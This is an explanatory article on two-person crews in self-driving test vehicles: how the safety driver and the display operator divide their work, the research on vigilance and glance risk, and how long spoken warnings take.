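# Two-Person Crews in Automated Test Vehicles: One Watching the Road, One Watching the System's Display

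## What is a two-person test crew, and who does what?

A two-person test crew is a pair of trained workers who ride in a self-driving car or truck while its developer is still testing it. One of them, the safety driver, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes control when needed. The other, the second operator, usually sits in the front passenger seat with a laptop or tablet and follows what the vehicle's software is doing. Developers and reporters have called the second operator a software operator, a technician, a co-pilot, a co-driver or an event tagger.

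The two supervise an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake the vehicle without human input. A takeover is when the safety driver switches from automated to manual control. In Uber's test cars, the driver could do this by turning the wheel, pressing a pedal or hitting a button. Safety drivers stay ready to take over at all times. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*, published in November 2018, described fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals.

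The crew is there mainly to catch silent failures, which are system errors that trigger no alert. Other faults set off a tone or an on-screen warning, but a person must notice a silent failure unaided. For example, if the software mistakes a cyclist for a bush, every internal check may still pass because the vehicle has no correct answer to check against.

### Why unfinished software drives on public roads

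Brad Templeton, a writer on robotic cars who has also consulted for Google's project, gave the usual justification for testing on public streets in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a post on the blog Brad Ideas from about May 2018. He begins by conceding that such testing puts the public at risk, but compares it to teaching teenagers to drive. They start in an empty parking lot, soon learn all they can there, and then go out on real streets beside an instructor who may have their own brake pedal. A developer can copy what it learns from one test car to the whole fleet, whereas a teenager's practice benefits only one driver.

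Templeton also thought the alternatives were too weak. Simulators of the time reproduced camera images passably but did poorly with radar and lidar (ranging by laser). A developer can record sensor data from a car with a human driver and check what the software would have decided at each moment, but once the software would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Templeton argued that nobody would trust a system with no record on real roads. Michael DeKort replied in a comment on the post that developers should do at least 99.99% of the work in simulation and that public testing would in time cause thousands of accidents, injuries and casualties.

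The risk to the public depends on the vehicle and crew together, and Templeton suggests estimating it that way. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software makes an error needing human help once every 5,000 miles, and that the crew misses one such error in 100. If the two rates are independent, an error goes uncorrected once every 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 miles. On Templeton's figures, that is about how far ordinary drivers travel per accident reported to the police, though the comparison is rough because not every uncorrected error ends in a crash. The actual distance between needed interventions has varied widely between companies. Templeton cites a reported 13 miles at Uber and 80,000 at Google.

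The weak point is the assumption that the crew's miss rate doesn't depend on the software's error rate. If the software improves tenfold, to one error in 50,000 miles, but the crew grows so used to its good behaviour that it now misses one error in ten, an error still goes uncaught every 500,000 miles on average, and testing is no safer than before. Templeton suspects that a merely "good" system may be riskier to supervise than a poor one, since a poor one needs help so often that people stay alert. He lists a second crew member as one remedy and expects a pair to miss fewer errors than a solo driver, but he offers no measurement of the difference.

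### What the second operator's screen shows

The screen is a perception display, which gives a live view of the objects the system has detected, often with their labels, their predicted paths and the vehicle's own planned path. *Team MIT Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Leonard, Barrett and colleagues, 2007) describes an early example from MIT's entry in a race for driverless cars. The display combined the road network and navigation data with coloured lidar returns, a camera picture, and blue shapes for the vehicles that the software was tracking through an intersection. Developers often build such displays with general robotics tools. AutoSens' *Pushing the boundaries for driverless vehicles* describes a demonstration in which the supplier Dataspeed ran RViz, a standard visualisation program for robots, on an ordinary laptop.

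The most basic layer of the display shows the objects the system has detected. By comparing it with the view through the windscreen, an operator can spot real objects that are missing from the screen and displayed objects that don't exist. Carnegie Mellon University's race car, Boss, detected a nonexistent obstacle in 2007. While backing off a curb, it raised a cloud of dust, then stopped and turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute. The recorded data later showed that the software had registered the dust as an obstacle (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*).

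Labels show the class the software has assigned to each object, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. The assigned class can affect how the system predicts the object will move.

Predicted paths show where the software expects other road users to go, and a wrong one can explain behaviour that looks senseless from outside. On another run, Boss stopped at a corner for about 20 seconds, then drove on partly across the centre line. The team had entered the wrong shape for the inner lanes, which the software used to extrapolate the motion of other vehicles, so it predicted that they were coming into Boss's lane. Urmson and colleagues reproduce a replay in which the software judged the gap between one vehicle's extrapolated path and a concrete wall too narrow.

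The planned path is the route the vehicle will follow over the next few seconds. Boss's planner generated candidate trajectories, scored each on its distance from obstacles and from the lane's centre, its smoothness and other measures, and chose the best one for the car to follow. When the screen shows this path, an operator can see a turn or stop coming slightly before the car begins it. Ryan Kelley, who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh from 2017 to 2018, told a reporter that he liked the lidar view because it let him check whether the car had detected what he saw and whether it was going to stop. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of the article.

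Displays usually also show system status, such as whether a sensor or program has stopped working. Carnegie Mellon's version, the Tartan Racing Operator Control Station, showed this and also let the person at the screen start and stop the software.

All of these layers come from the software's output. If the sensors or the software miss a pedestrian, that part of the display is empty, just as it would be if the road there were clear.

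### Three jobs in one seat

"Monitoring the software" can mean quite different work, and the case for calling it a safety measure changes with the work.

The second operator's best-documented job is logging. They mark events in the vehicle's log with a note on what happened, which developers call tagging, and engineers review the notes afterwards. In 2015 Juneau Empire's *Google's driverless car drivers ride a career less traveled* described the person in Google's front passenger seat typing notes about problems to fix and traffic scenarios to study. Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019) formally defined the job. The "Pilot" behind the wheel concentrated solely on safe operation, while the "Co-Pilot" was responsible for "monitoring and annotating the behavior of the self-driving system via a laptop". ITS International reported that even when Uber sent cars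 out under manual control, a specialist in the passenger seat would document notable events. A good log can help make later software safer, but it doesn't directly protect pedestrians during the drive, and typing it takes the second operator's eyes off both the road and the moving picture on the screen.

The second operator may also read the display aloud, giving call-outs, which are short spoken reports such as the position of a vehicle shown on the screen, so that the safety driver can keep watching the road while learning what the system has detected and plans to do. This could prevent a crash on the same drive, but only if the operator notices the error and reports it clearly, with enough time for the driver to act. Neither Google's early descriptions of its crews nor Uber's 2019 definition settles whether the second operator was supposed to give call-outs, because "monitor" could mean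 commenting continuously or typing in silence.

A second operator may also act as another lookout. Templeton describes this person as mostly watching the software but looking at the road fairly often. They can shout about anything urgent and cover for a safety driver who wants to look away for a couple of seconds or shift in the seat. He considers such tiny breaks wise in any monotonous task. The safety case here rests on human redundancy, not the display. Two people have overlapping responsibility for a task so that one can catch what the other misses, which works only while the second operator is looking at the road.

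One person often does all three jobs and has to divide their visual attention among them. Readers can therefore infer little about safety from a company's claim that it "used two operators" unless they know what the second operator did.

### From race teams to an industry habit

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, then held an Urban Challenge in 2007 on the streets of a former air force base. The cars competed empty, but the teams did much of their testing with people on board. Boss, which won in 2007, was a Chevrolet Tahoe that kept its steering wheel and pedals so that a safety driver could quickly take control. Its builders added a centre console with power and network outlets for developers' laptops. MIT's car also had back-seat power outlets for passengers' laptops, according to *A Perception-Driven Autonomous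 Urban Vehicle* by Leonard, How and colleagues.

Carnegie Mellon's team also had a "test software operator", who debriefed the developers immediately after each formal system test, based on first-hand experience of how the code had performed. A written report followed within 48 hours. The team therefore already had both roles of the later crew, with one person responsible for the controls and another for the code. Urmson and colleagues say the laptop outlets were meant to allow longer and more productive testing. The second seat probably began as a place for debugging and took on its safety role later, though this is an inference from how the teams equipped their cars.

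Google hired members of these teams, including Chris Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team. In October 2010 it announced that its cars had covered more than 140,000 miles. Google said in the announcement, reproduced in Memex's *What Google’s driving at*, that the cars were "never unmanned". A trained safety driver sat behind the wheel and could take over as easily as one disengages cruise control, with "a trained software operator in the passenger seat to monitor the software". eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles* calls the second person a software engineer, and Physics Today's *Google developing robotic cars* (2010) calls them a technician.

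Templeton, in *Google Robocars*, adds that Google told its drivers to take the wheel at any sense of risk and not to hesitate, so they sometimes took over when the car would have coped. He also gives a legal reason for having people aboard. California officials accepted the tests because a human was responsible and watching, though one person in the driver's seat could presumably have met that condition. Templeton credits Google with pioneering two-person crews on the road and traces the idea to the DARPA teams. He knew members of the Google team for years, so he is well informed but not especially detached.

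Axios reported in November 2018 that safety drivers "typically work in pairs". One watched the surroundings while the other rode with a laptop, monitoring the computing system and annotating the drive. Companies usually limited a stint in the driver's seat to about two hours, and the partners swapped jobs often. Training typically lasted at least a month and included track sessions in which instructors introduced faults, such as a sudden hard turn of the steering wheel. No federal rule required these practices, and not every company used pairs. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' affiliate, used two people per crew, but that Uber had cut its crews to one less than five months before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

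### Why attention fades

This kind of supervision is hard partly because of the decline of vigilance, a well-studied weakness in which people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the classic demonstration, in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made an occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

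Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a system that rarely fails. It comes from experience of the system's reliability, so even a well-rested person can have it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements common to most definitions: a human monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some reasonable standard, and performs worse as a result. They note that researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices.

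In a classic experiment summarised by Merritt and colleagues, people who had other tasks to do while monitoring automation were most complacent when its reliability was high and constant. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference to complacency. Consistent with this, eye-tracking studies found that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Moving that part to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, which suggests that a person can look in the right direction and still attend to something else.

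These are laboratory results, and conditions in a test car could make complacency more or less likely. A safety driver who only watches the road is, in principle, close to the single-task condition. A driver who must also consult a display and write notes is closer to the condition in which complacency appeared. Limits on driving time and frequent swaps address vigilance, but not the complacency that builds slowly when a system is almost always right. Templeton thinks company helps, because working in pairs is less boring and a driver is unlikely to "completely zone out" next to a colleague. That is plausible, but he gives no data for it. The second operator is also monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and has the same weaknesses. Two people who share a watch may also each put in less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

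## Why give the road and the display to different people?

A lone person in a test car has to watch the road and handle whatever work the software creates. Most developers preferred to divide these jobs between two people. Jalopnik contacted all 52 companies with a Californian test permit for its March 2018 article *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*, and two-person crews were the norm among those that replied. Ford and its partner Argo AI divided the jobs this way, as did Toyota's research institute, which said its two crew members talked constantly. At Nissan, a test engineer rode in the passenger or rear seat to monitor and operate the system.

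The companies described the division without giving reasons for it. The usual arguments are that screen work takes the driver's eyes off the road, that a second person can write down details the log would miss, and that company and occasional short breaks keep the driver alert. Much data supports only the first argument, that looking away from the road is dangerous.

### The danger of looking away

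At 45 mph a car travels about 40 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. In naturalistic driving studies, cameras and sensors record volunteers on their everyday trips, and researchers have used these recordings to measure how such glances relate to crashes.

Han, Guo and Klauer (2023), in *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration*, used SHRP 2, a large American study of this kind in which reviewers had coded from video where each driver was looking. They compared six-second clips of crashes, each starting five seconds before the event that set off the crash, with six-second clips of ordinary driving, and noted the longest single glance away from the road in each. On roads other than limited-access highways, that glance lasted more than two seconds in 10.9% of the crash clips, compared with 1.0% of the ordinary ones.

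Researchers usually express such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a long glance were 10.9 to 89.1 in the crash clips and 1.0 to 99.0 in ordinary driving, a ratio of about 12. Because crashes are rare, this means that drivers who looked away for that long crashed roughly 12 times as often as those who didn't. Han and colleagues also broke the risk down by where drivers looked and for how long, always comparing with clips whose longest glance was two seconds or less.

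| Road or manoeuvre | Odds ratio, glance of 2–3 s | Odds ratio, glance of 3–4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Limited-access highways | 2.5 | no estimate |
| All other roads | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| Other roads: straight stretch | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Other roads: straight on at an intersection | 4.9 | 54.7 |
| Other roads: turning at an intersection | 22.7 | no estimate |

Very few clips contained glances this long, so the larger numbers are highly uncertain, and the zero reflects a shortage of cases rather than safety. The general pattern is more reliable. Risk tends to rise with the length of the glance, fastest at intersections, where Han and colleagues put the sharpest increases at about 2.7 and 3.7 seconds.

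Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, found a smaller effect when they also counted near-crashes and compared each driver with themselves in similar conditions. If a driver's eyes were off the road for a total of two seconds or more out of six, the odds of a crash or near-crash were 1.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.0). For three seconds or more out of fifteen, the odds were 1.3 times as high (1.1 to 1.6). Totals matter here because someone writing a note usually looks down several times. Han and colleagues found lower odds ratios for total time than for one unbroken glance, such as 3.9 against 7.2 for two to three seconds on the same kind of road. Writing a note in several quick looks therefore seems to reduce the danger but not remove it.

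All these drivers were steering for themselves. In a test car the system handles most hazards, and a glance away does no harm unless the software fails at about the same time, so the odds ratios don't carry over directly. But the exposure is still easy to work out. Suppose a lone operator looks at a screen for two seconds, six times a minute. Their eyes are off the road for 12 seconds of every minute, so a silent failure that starts at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of starting during a glance. On average the glance then lasts another second, and at 45 mph the car travels 20 metres in that time, before the operator even begins to take in the road.

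The position of the screen also matters. Han and colleagues counted a look at the instrument panel as eyes on the road, but a look at the centre of the dashboard as eyes off it. Test cars typically had their monitor in the centre, according to Jalopnik. Having a colleague watch the screen removes this work-related reason for the driver to look away, but not personal ones such as a phone.

### What a note made on the spot can add

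Like Uber, at least one other company made notes part of the operator's job. In the week of Uber's fatal crash in March 2018, Claims Journal described a job listing from Adecco, a staffing agency working with Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. The job included giving engineers concise written and oral feedback and completing daily reports.

Live notes are useful because a log can record that the safety driver took over, along with the car's speed, position and sensor data, but not what the driver was thinking. Axios reported that drivers typically intervene because a situation looks tricky to them. Argo AI encouraged this with a "no heroes" policy, under which drivers were supposed to step in before the car got too close to trouble. Many takeovers therefore happen before anything has gone wrong, and an engineer who sees only the recording may be unable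 to tell whether the driver spotted a real error or was just being careful. With a short note that the driver distrusted a wobbling cyclist, the engineer would know which it was.

This is a weaker argument for a second person than it seems, because the driver knows the reason best and could say it aloud for a microphone to record or explain it to an engineer after the drive.

Annotation from recordings also works well for some purposes. The SHRP 2 reviewers sorted about 120 hours of video into 21 categories of gaze after the trips, and Carnegie Mellon's team used recorded data to find out why Boss had stopped at a cloud of dust. But reviewing raw video takes a lot of labour, so somebody or something has to pick out the moments worth watching. In the cars that Klauer and colleagues studied, the equipment flagged 90 seconds of data for review whenever a measurement crossed a threshold, such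 as braking at 0.76 g. A similar trigger in a test car would catch violent takeovers but miss a moment when the software labelled a cyclist as a bush and drove past without incident. An attentive person at the display might well tag that moment. Engineers could write other searches for such errors, but only for those they had thought of.

A developer can also make tagging quicker. The cars in the 100-Car study had an incident button above the rear-view mirror, presumably so that a driver could flag an event with one press. Klauer and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the risk such an interface adds. In their abstract, the odds of a crash or near-crash were 1.4 times as high during tasks that took one or two glances or button presses as with no extra task, and 2.3 times as high during tasks that took more. A table in the same report gives slightly lower figures, 1.3 and 2.1. A quick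 touch is therefore safer than typing, but it probably still adds some risk.

The total added risk depends on how often the driver has to use the screen. After Uber cut its crews to one, the remaining driver entered data on a screen only "in rare cases", according to Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018). If the entries were rare, even a doubled risk for a few seconds would add little to the risk over a whole shift.

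Neither Axios nor Claims Journal reports how often a live note explained something that the recording could not. The argument that live notes improve data quality is plausible, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

### Company, conversation and short rests

People in the industry agreed that safety drivers' work was boring. Eran Sandhaus, a former Aptiv vice president who had overseen the supplier's automated driving work, said so to Claims Journal. Shifts typically lasted eight hours. If boredom turns into drowsiness, the danger may be large. Klauer and colleagues found that drowsiness multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 38.7 when they matched drivers and conditions, but by only 4.2 when they compared the events with randomly chosen driving. Because these estimates differ so widely, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

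It would therefore matter a good deal if company kept the driver alert, as Templeton claims on Brad Ideas. His claim is untested, and the closest evidence is about passengers in ordinary cars.

In the master's thesis *Understanding how Passengers Assist Adult Drivers*, Reader (2019) cites earlier research in which adult drivers had a lower crash risk with a passenger aboard. Passengers might help by noticing things the driver hasn't, taking over some of the mental work and encouraging responsible driving. But according to Reader, no one had yet studied whether or how passengers assist adult drivers on everyday trips.

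The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research body, found that drivers aged 16 or 17 with a passenger aged 35 or older had a 46% lower risk of a police-reported crash than those with no passengers (relative risk 0.54, confidence interval 0.35 to 0.84). Their risk per mile of dying in a crash was 62% lower (0.38, 0.24 to 0.60), but young passengers were a risk factor. A parent beside a teenager is a poor model for two trained colleagues, and teenagers may also make different kinds of trips with their families than they make alone.

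Conversation can also impair driving. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (2018), a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 4,382 participants, found that talking to a passenger moderately worsened driving performance. The effects were similar to those of phone calls, which slowed reactions, made drivers worse at detecting objects or signals, and increased collisions in the experiments.

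Records of real driving don't show a clear harm from talking to passengers. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, reports an odds ratio of 1.3 from an American naturalistic study with 905 crashes. The confidence interval is 0.79 to 2.04, which is compatible with anything from a one-fifth reduction to a doubling. SWOV's table gives the same interval for talking on a handheld phone, which may be a copying error. Klauer and colleagues found odds significantly below 1 for long-lasting activities taken together, a group that includes talking with passengers among other activities.

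SWOV suggests that phone calls appear to affect driving differently in experiments and on real roads because drivers on real roads choose when to talk, while those in simulator studies are usually told when to. A test crew can likewise chat on an empty road and fall silent before a junction. But the second operator has to make call-outs when something is happening, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide to how much call-outs distract the driver. On the other hand, a call-out is about the road and may draw the driver's attention to a hazard. Constant talk like that described by Toyota could help or hurt, depending on what the operator says and when.

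Templeton recommends that drivers take tiny breaks, while the second operator covers, only in relatively safe situations. The glance data support that limit: glances of two to three seconds had an odds ratio of 2.7 on straight stretches and 22.7 in turns at intersections. Even on an empty road, the second operator has to look up from the laptop before the driver looks away. If something then happens and the second operator shouts, the driver still has to look back, understand the situation and act. Templeton has no data on how well crews manage this, or on whether drivers look away more often because they have a colleague beside them.

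Longer rests from driving are easier to justify with a crew of two. In an eight-hour shift spent entirely driving, the pair can alternate two-hour stints, the usual limit, so that each person drives for four hours. A solo driver would have to park for breaks or drive all eight hours. This benefit comes from having a second qualified driver, whatever that person does in the passenger seat.

### What the second seat costs

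Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research in Michigan told Claims Journal that one person was "clearly cheaper", though he said two or even three were common in more demanding tests. The Adecco listing offered $20 an hour, so a second operator at that rate would add $160 per car for each eight-hour shift. Uber had 215 test cars in January 2018. Adding a second person to every car in a fleet of that size for one shift a day, 250 days a year, would cost $8.6 million a year in wages (215 × $160 × 250).

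The supply of trained operators can also limit testing. Four hundred operators can crew 400 cars if they work alone but only 200 if they work in pairs, which halves the miles driven. Uber's fleet was covering 80,000 miles a week, so by this estimate the same staff working in pairs would have covered 40,000.

If the software needs a fixed number of test miles before it is ready, using pairs spreads those miles over a longer period. This exposes the public to less risk in any given week, but the total harm still depends on how safe each mile is. A second operator may be worth the money just for making each mile safer, but one who only improves the notes is harder to justify because there are cheaper ways to get the same data.

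### Better data and safer driving

The glance studies give a good reason to take the screen away from the driver, but not necessarily to hire someone else to read it. A developer could have the driver work alone, with no display and nothing to tag, then record the whole drive and have engineers annotate it afterward. The driver would then have no more screen work than in a two-person crew. Any further safety benefit from the second person has to come from call-outs, watching the road or keeping the driver alert. The passenger studies covered situations too different from test driving to show how large that benefit is.

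The operator may also have to take notes and warn the driver within the same few seconds, because when the car does something odd, there is a lot to write down and the driver may need a warning. Speaking first gives the driver more time, but the note is less fresh and may lose some detail. Nissan sometimes put the engineer in the rear seat, where the view ahead is worse, which suggests that it didn't rely on that person mainly as a lookout.

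Company rules don't always show whether the second person was there mainly to take notes or to help catch failures. Waymo told Jalopnik that it had begun using single drivers in 2015, and only in vehicles with validated hardware and software. It kept two people for new hardware or software, new drivers, and new cities or road types. In those conditions a crew is likely to have the most to write down and the greatest risk of missing a failure, so either purpose would lead to the same rule.

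As the software improves and logging becomes easier, there is less to write down, so a second operator whose job is taking notes looks unnecessary. But the crew may still need help watching the road, because complacency grows as failures become rare.

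## What can the person at the display catch in time?

A call-out takes time, which is not needed when the driver sees the danger directly. Call-outs therefore help most when an error appears on the display before the driver can notice it by watching the road. Whether it does depends on the kind of error.

### Which errors reach the screen first

A missing object is the hardest error to find on a perception display. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian at the kerb, the display shows an empty kerb, and the second operator can find the error only by looking up at the road. The safety driver can see the pedestrian but can't tell that the system has missed them, because the car behaves the same way in either case until it is time to slow down. The crew can find the error before then if the driver says "pedestrian, right" and the operator answers that the display shows nobody. If neither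 speaks, the first clue is that the car doesn't slow down, which the driver is better placed to notice.

A crew can more easily catch an object that appears on the display but doesn't exist. The operator reports it, and the driver looks and sees nothing there. The main danger is that the vehicle will brake or swerve for no reason, which can cause a crash if another vehicle is following closely.

A wrong label is visible on the screen from the start, but the operator has to know the right one to notice the mistake. Something labelled "bush" that is moving along a cycle lane looks odd even on the screen alone. A van labelled "bus" looks reasonable until somebody checks outside, but that mistake is usually harmless. If the software labels a cyclist as a bush, however, it may predict no movement, and the driver will see no sign of the error until the car fails to give way. An operator who spots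 the label early could be many seconds ahead of the driver, but only by checking the road often and quickly judging which wrong labels are dangerous.

Wrong predicted paths also appear on the screen before they affect the driving. Some are clearly implausible, like a line that takes an oncoming car through a wall. Most look reasonable, and the evidence against them is outside the car, such as a flashing indicator or a pedestrian looking at a phone. The driver can often guess better what people will do next, while the operator knows what the software has predicted, so they have to talk to find out where the two differ.

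The second operator has the best chance of noticing a problem before the driver does when the system plans something unsafe, because the driver sees nothing wrong until the vehicle begins the manoeuvre. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays in a driving simulator that drew the path three to five seconds ahead. If a test car is about to turn into a one-way street from the wrong end, an operator with such a display may have several seconds to warn the driver. That is the upper limit, because planning software keeps recalculating the path, so a bad plan can appear with much less notice and can vanish before the vehicle acts on it. An operator who reports every bad plan immediately will give many false warnings, but waiting to see whether the plan persists leaves less time to warn the driver.

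Some bad plans look good on the display. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian, it may plan a path straight through them, and a display that draws only detected objects will show that path as clear. A camera image on the display, like the one MIT's team had in 2007, would help because it would show the pedestrian even if the system hadn't detected them.

If a sensor or software fault sets off a tone, both crew members hear it at once. The operator can help when a fault is partial, for example if a lidar returns fewer points than usual or the picture has frozen while the car is still moving. A status panel doesn't help when the system fails without reporting a fault. In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, there were no faults or diagnostic messages, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings quoted by the broadcaster KQED.

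### Call-outs in test trucks

*Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020), published in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, gives a detailed account of call-outs in self-driving trucks. Park interviewed Chuck Price, chief product officer of the truck developer TuSimple, and Jon Rainwater, who trained test drivers for Waymo's truck programme.

The person in the right-hand seat watched a computer-drawn picture of the surroundings on a laptop and read out what the system had detected and how it was reacting. The driver, in the left-hand seat, checked these reports by looking through the windows and in the mirrors. At TuSimple, for example, "left corner pocket" meant that the screen showed a vehicle at the truck's left rear corner. The driver looked in the mirror and confirmed it was there. Park compares this scripted shorthand to the callouts in an airliner cockpit, where one pilot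 reads out altitude and speed to the pilot who is flying.

The technician also called out what the truck was about to do. Rainwater said he was always predicting the truck's next move and comparing his prediction with what the technician told him. This routine works well for catching unsafe plans, because the driver can notice a mismatch before the truck acts.

Call-outs are less useful for catching objects the system has missed, because the check runs from the screen to the road. If the operator calls out a vehicle that doesn't exist, the driver can look in the mirror and see that nothing is there, but when the system misses a vehicle, the driver has to notice that the operator hasn't mentioned it. Price said the driver was responsible for making sure that the real surroundings matched the screen, which in principle includes missing vehicles. But a driver who relies on call-outs has to remember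 everything the operator has and hasn't mentioned, which is hard in dense traffic. The crew could close this gap by also having the driver name hazards and the operator confirm them on the screen, though they would have to talk a good deal more.

Each confirmation also briefly takes the driver's eyes off the road ahead. Park describes the operator as always "head-down watching the computer screen", so during a mirror check there may be nobody looking forward.

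Either person could end automated driving by saying "disengage", and the driver would then take manual control. At TuSimple, however, the driver stayed in command. The operator could make recommendations but was not supposed to give orders or try to take over the vehicle. Price, who is a pilot, argued that this made testing safer by avoiding confusion about who decides. Another reason was probably practical, since most of the technicians at Waymo had no commercial driving licence.

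These two rules conflict if the operator says "disengage" and the driver disagrees. It is unclear from Park's account whether a TuSimple driver had to take over at once or could first decide if the operator was right. Deciding first avoids some needless takeovers, but at 65 mph the truck travels 29 metres for every second the driver takes to decide. A needless takeover usually loses only some test data, though braking hard in traffic has its own risks.

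A developer could instead give the second person a way to control the vehicle. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, did this on a test track with no other traffic. In their experiment, a supervisor in the passenger seat took control if the driver didn't respond to an alert. On a public road, two people who can both steer or brake may counteract each other, which is the confusion Price wanted to avoid.

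Testing the system can also delay the driver's response. Rainwater described a car that comes up fast from behind and may cut in front of the truck to reach an exit. The technician follows it on the screen while the driver watches the mirrors. Rainwater's instinct might be to slow down and give the car room, but the crew wants to see how the system responds, so the driver holds off. Price said TuSimple generally stopped testing when people nearby were driving badly.

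Uber's second operators had different duties. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* on the Tempe crash says that the "co-pilot" had to identify abnormal driving, call out road signs, help navigate and communicate with the base. The list doesn't include reading out detected objects. Calling out a stop sign lets the driver check that the car is slowing for it, but doesn't reveal that the system has missed a pedestrian.

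Price and Rainwater were describing their own companies' procedures to a reporter. Neither gave figures for how many errors the call-outs caught or how often a call-out came too late. No one can observe those crews now. IEEE Spectrum's *This Year, Autonomous Trucks Will Take to the Road* reports that by December 2023 TuSimple was planning to close its American business and Waymo had halted its truck programme.

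### How long a spoken warning takes

A warning from the second seat takes five steps: the system processes its sensor data and draws the result, the operator notices the problem, the operator speaks, the driver understands, and the driver steers or brakes. A driver who sees the danger directly can skip three of them. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Operator warns driver | Driver sees the danger |
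|---|---|---|
| Display delay | 0.3 s | none |
| Noticing | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Speaking | 0.7 s | none |
| Understanding the words | 0.5 s | none |
| Acting | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Total | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Distance at 65 mph (29 m/s) | 87 m | 44 m |

On these figures, a call-out is faster only if the display shows the problem at least 1.5 seconds before the driver could see any sign of it outside. If an unsafe lane change appears on the screen five seconds ahead, a call-out lets the driver take control two seconds before the truck starts to move across. Without one, the driver takes control 1.5 seconds after it starts, so the call-out gains 3.5 seconds, or about 100 metres. If the plan appears only one second ahead, a driver who relies on the call-out takes control two seconds after the truck starts to move, half a second later than without it. An object missing from the display usually gives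 the operator no head start.

This comparison assumes that the driver is paying attention. A driver who is daydreaming or looking at a phone may take far longer than 1.5 seconds to see the danger, or may never see it. In that case, even a slow call-out is much better than none. The operator may also take several seconds to notice an error that appears while they are typing a note.

The extra time matters most when the truck has to stop. Park mentions a look-ahead of four or five seconds, which is 116 to 145 metres at 65 mph. Suppose a stationary car is 145 metres ahead and the truck can brake at 5 m/s², another illustrative figure. The truck's braking distance is then 29² ÷ (2 × 5) = 84 metres. A driver who sees the car directly travels 44 metres before braking and stops after 128 metres, just short of the car. A driver who waits for the call-out travels 87 metres before braking, would need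 171 metres to stop, and hits the car at about 36 mph. With only four seconds of look-ahead, neither driver would stop in time.

Some hazards develop too quickly for the operator to call them out. FreightWaves' *Rise of the robot trucks challenged by the reckless and the unknown* describes a ride in which a TuSimple truck was turning right into the company's driveway when a Jeep sped past on its right, partly in the bicycle lane. The safety driver braked hard. He thought the system would have stopped by itself, but waiting for the operator to confirm that it had detected the Jeep would have been risky.

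Researchers have measured parts of this chain, mostly with drivers responding to an alert. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, describes taking back control as a series of mental and physical stages that begins with looking back at the road and scanning the scene. A safety driver who is already watching the road should get through those first stages quickly.

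Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite response times of 2 to 3.5 seconds from a range of studies, about 7 seconds from one simulator study, and less than one second from experiments in real driving. Like an alert, the word "disengage" has one meaning and calls for one response. If a response of 1 to 3.5 seconds replaces the last two steps in the table, the whole warning takes 2.7 to 5.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 78 to 151 metres. The lower end is more likely for a trained driver whose hands are already at the wheel. "Left corner pocket" probably takes longer to act on than "disengage", because the driver has to work out what it implies.

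How quickly a driver reacts to an alert also depends on what they are doing when it comes. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues had 14 people ride in a partly automated car at 30 and 50 km/h on a straight test track. Thirty seconds after the automation started, a sound signaled them to take over. Reaction times differed significantly between tasks such as searching a bag for screws and typing a text backwards on a phone. A safety driver shouldn't be doing anything similar, but the time needed for a call-out isn't fixed either.

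The vehicle can slow the last step, when the driver takes over the steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. In every automated run, the system steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect them. In one mode, drivers got full control of the steering by turning the wheel with a small force. In the other, the driver and the system steered at the same time. Participants said that resistance to their steering made them feel less in control. A test vehicle can avoid this resistance by giving the driver full control as soon as they firmly turn the wheel.

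### Experiments with perception displays

Researchers have tested whether people catch more of a system's errors when they can see what it has detected or plans to do. In most of these studies, the person who sees the display is alone in a simulator and can also steer and brake, so the studies don't test how one person warns another.

Wang and colleagues tested 48 drivers on six silent failures each, meaning that no alert sounded. One group saw the ordinary road scene. The other groups saw the same scene with boxes and labels around detected objects, with the planned path as a green line, or with both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the green line ran straight into it.

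The drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events (85%) in the paper's summary of results. The type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2). Lighting and the hazard itself mattered much more. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

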